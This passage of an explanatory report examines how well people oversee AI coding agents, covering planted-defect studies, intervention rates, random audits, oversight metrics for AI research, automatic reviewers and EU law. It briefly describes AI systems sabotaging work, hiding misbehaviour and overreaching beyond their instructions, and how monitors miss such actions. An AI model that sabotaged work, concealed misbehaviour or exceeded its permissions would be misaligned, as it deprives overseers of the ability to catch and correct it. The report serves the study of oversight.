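In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The researchers had planted a silent defect in two of the tasks, where the code passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read the code, test it and question the agent, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

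The reviewers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a company would learn little by asking its reviewers whether they had checked the work properly.

People who knew Python better caught more defects. The six beginners fixed 17% of them, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, though a small difference could easily go undetected among 36 people.

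Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log of messages and clicks would therefore show less activity when people were checking more carefully.

Watchfulness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The drop is consistent with complacency, but the 11 cases come from only six people.

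The 39% catch rate applies only to this study's tasks and to defects that the researchers designed to pass the checks. The share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Professional developers may do better on code they know and have to maintain.

A better display doesn't necessarily help people catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first had 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise three web tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that reached an answer, 16 were wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

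The researchers then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the study shows that faster reviewing is no better evidence of good oversight than fewer interventions.

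### Two readings of experienced users

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more turns, which could mean that oversight improves with experience. Anthropic takes this as a sign of "active monitoring" by people with better instincts for when to step in. It argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

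The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable view, noting that experienced users grant agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". A critic could add that these users may interrupt more only because they give the agent harder work. Both readings fit the rise from 5 to 9 interruptions per 100 turns.

| | Errors per 100 turns | Share caught | Interruptions | Misses |
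|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Experienced users who monitor better | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Experienced users with harder tasks | 18 | 50% | 9 | 9 |

If new users also refuse permission for four bad actions per 100 turns, they catch nine errors in total, the same number as experienced users. In that case, the experienced users' extra interruptions only replace the new users' refusals.

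Other studies give the active-monitoring reading limited support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But those who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited what their agents did. In the planted-defect experiment, people who had used agents more were no better at catching defects. The interruptions show that many experienced users are still watching, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they catch a larger share of errors than new users.

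### Checking untouched runs and planting errors

A company can estimate how many errors people miss by having someone carefully check a random sample of runs in which nobody intervened. In the opening example, if each task has at most one error, 85 of every 100 second-year runs have no intervention. Of those 85, 5 contain an error (6%) if the agent improved, and 25 do (29%) if people noticed less. An audit of 50 of these runs would find about 3 errors in the first case and 15 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

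The sample of runs to audit has to be random. If staff choose the runs, they will pick those that already look suspicious, and relying on user reports leaves out errors that nobody has noticed.

The auditors also miss errors. If they found only 39% of them, as the participants in the planted-defect experiment did, the audit in the worse case would turn up about 6 errors instead of 15. The company would then estimate 10 misses per 100 runs when there were 25. Auditors therefore need more time, better tests or more expertise than the people whose work they check.

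Planting errors measures the catch rate directly. The company inserts harmless mistakes into the agent's work, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before anyone uses the result. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. If they catch 15, it is 37.5%, with an interval of about 24% to 53%. Forty planted errors are thus enough to tell the two explanations in the example apart. The company can also work backwards to the agent's error rate:

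$$E = \frac{I - N}{d}$$

With 15 interventions, none of them needless, a catch rate of 37.5% implies 40 errors, so the agent has not improved.

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Easy errors, such as a misspelt variable name, would make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers who know about the test may also pay more attention, which improves the work but distorts the measurement. To compare new and experienced users, Anthropic or one of its customers could plant the same errors in the agent's work for both groups and count how many each group catches.

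### Oversight metrics for AI research

AI companies increasingly use agents to develop their next models, where an unnoticed error could affect every later system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for this work. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets.

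The gap can widen even if people check as much as before. Suppose agents produce 200 pieces of code a week and researchers review 100. If the agents later produce 1,000 and the researchers still review 100, the share reviewed falls from 50% to 10%. The gap can also narrow, for example if agents make fewer errors or if AI tools help people find them.

| Metric | What the company records | Main weakness |
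|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | The share of sabotage attempts caught when researchers tell an AI system to subvert a test copy of the workflow | The test may be unrealistic, and it doesn't show whether an AI system would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI outputs with defects, by type of human review, and how long each defect took to find | Later checks miss some defects, and people disagree about what counts as one |
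| Researcher time | The share of working time spent on activities such as reviewing AI outputs | Time doesn't measure mental effort or the quality of the review |
| Subversion incidents | The number and severity of real attempts to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Successful concealment leaves no record |
| High-stakes decisions | Researchers' accounts of how AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and who checked it | Researchers may understate the AI's role |
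| Permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval | A list of required approvals doesn't show how carefully people give them |

None of these is an intervention rate. Red-teaming is a version of planting errors that uses sabotage instead of ordinary mistakes. The retrospectives are close to an audit of untouched runs, because Chan and colleagues suggest applying them to random subsets of outputs, such as code changes and experiment analyses.

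The retrospectives could make review look less effective than it is, because people usually review the riskiest work most closely. Closely reviewed code may therefore contain more defects than code that nobody read, even if review helps. Randomly assigning similar outputs to light or thorough review would avoid this problem.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the three most feasible metrics, which are researcher time, high-stakes decisions and permission lists. They expect the retrospectives to take the most effort. That order makes practical sense, but none of the three easier metrics measures how many errors people miss, so a company that stopped there would know how much oversight it had arranged but not how well it worked.

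### When a low rate becomes a target

Once a company rewards a low intervention rate, people can lower it without reducing the agent's mistakes, for example by replacing the human approver. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second AI agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In the paper's example, 720 of 10,000 actions need permission. In manual mode, all 720 would stop for human approval. In the new mode, the second agent approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and asks the user about the other three. Stops for human approval fall from 720 to 3, although the main agent is the same.

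Whether this weakens oversight depends on what people were doing before. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which lets it do almost anything. The second agent is probably an improvement for those users, since it refused 90.3% of the test actions that exceeded an agent's instructions.

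Anthropic's equivalent is less reassuring. Its automatic reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic describes the mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve each action.

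Developers can also train an agent to ask less. Suppose its training reward is 1 for a correct result, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each question, and that asking always leads to a correct result. An agent that would guess correctly with probability $p$ gets a higher expected reward from asking only if

$$1 - \lambda > p$$

An agent with a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question asks whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 90%, while one with a penalty of 0.4 asks only when that chance is below 60%. At a 70% chance, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the agent guess instead of ask, and 30% of those guesses are wrong. The agent therefore asks fewer questions and makes more errors. If people miss most of the new errors, the intervention rate falls too.

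Careless approvals may have a similar effect. Companies can use people's responses to agents as training data, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If users approve harmful actions without reading the prompts, an agent trained on those approvals learns that the actions were acceptable.

Targets can also lead staff to let more errors through. Suppose a manager tells a team to halve its 30 interventions per 100 tasks, and people start to step in only when they are certain of an error. If they are certain about half of the errors they notice, they reach the target of 15 interventions, but uncorrected errors rise from 10 to 25. Rankings of self-driving cars created the same incentive by penalising companies with cautious test drivers. A manager who wants fewer interventions can guard against this by setting a limit on the errors that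 audits find in untouched runs, and by not penalising people for unnecessary interventions.

### What the law requires

European law requires human oversight of some uses of AI but does not set an intervention rate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Most coding agents are not high-risk unless someone uses them for such a purpose.

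The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

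These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

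An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone click "approve". According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a person's involvement has to be meaningful, and that person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automatically calculated credit score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it.

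Suppose an agent recommends rejecting 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter overturns 10 of those recommendations. She may have read every application and disagreed with 10, or she may have spent eight seconds on each and noticed only the most obvious mistakes. Overturning 200 wouldn't prove that her oversight was meaningful either, since she might have chosen them carelessly or lacked the information to judge the other 800. To show that it was, the employer would need evidence of her training and authority, the time and information she had for each case, and how often she catches errors when tested.

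Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues against such rules, which it says would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from lighter rules. Yan's experiment supports its argument only in part. People who decided on every action let through 40% of the overreach, but they still blocked more than people in either of the other groups. Those participants made 18 decisions each, while a rule on approvals would apply to people who make hundreds a day.
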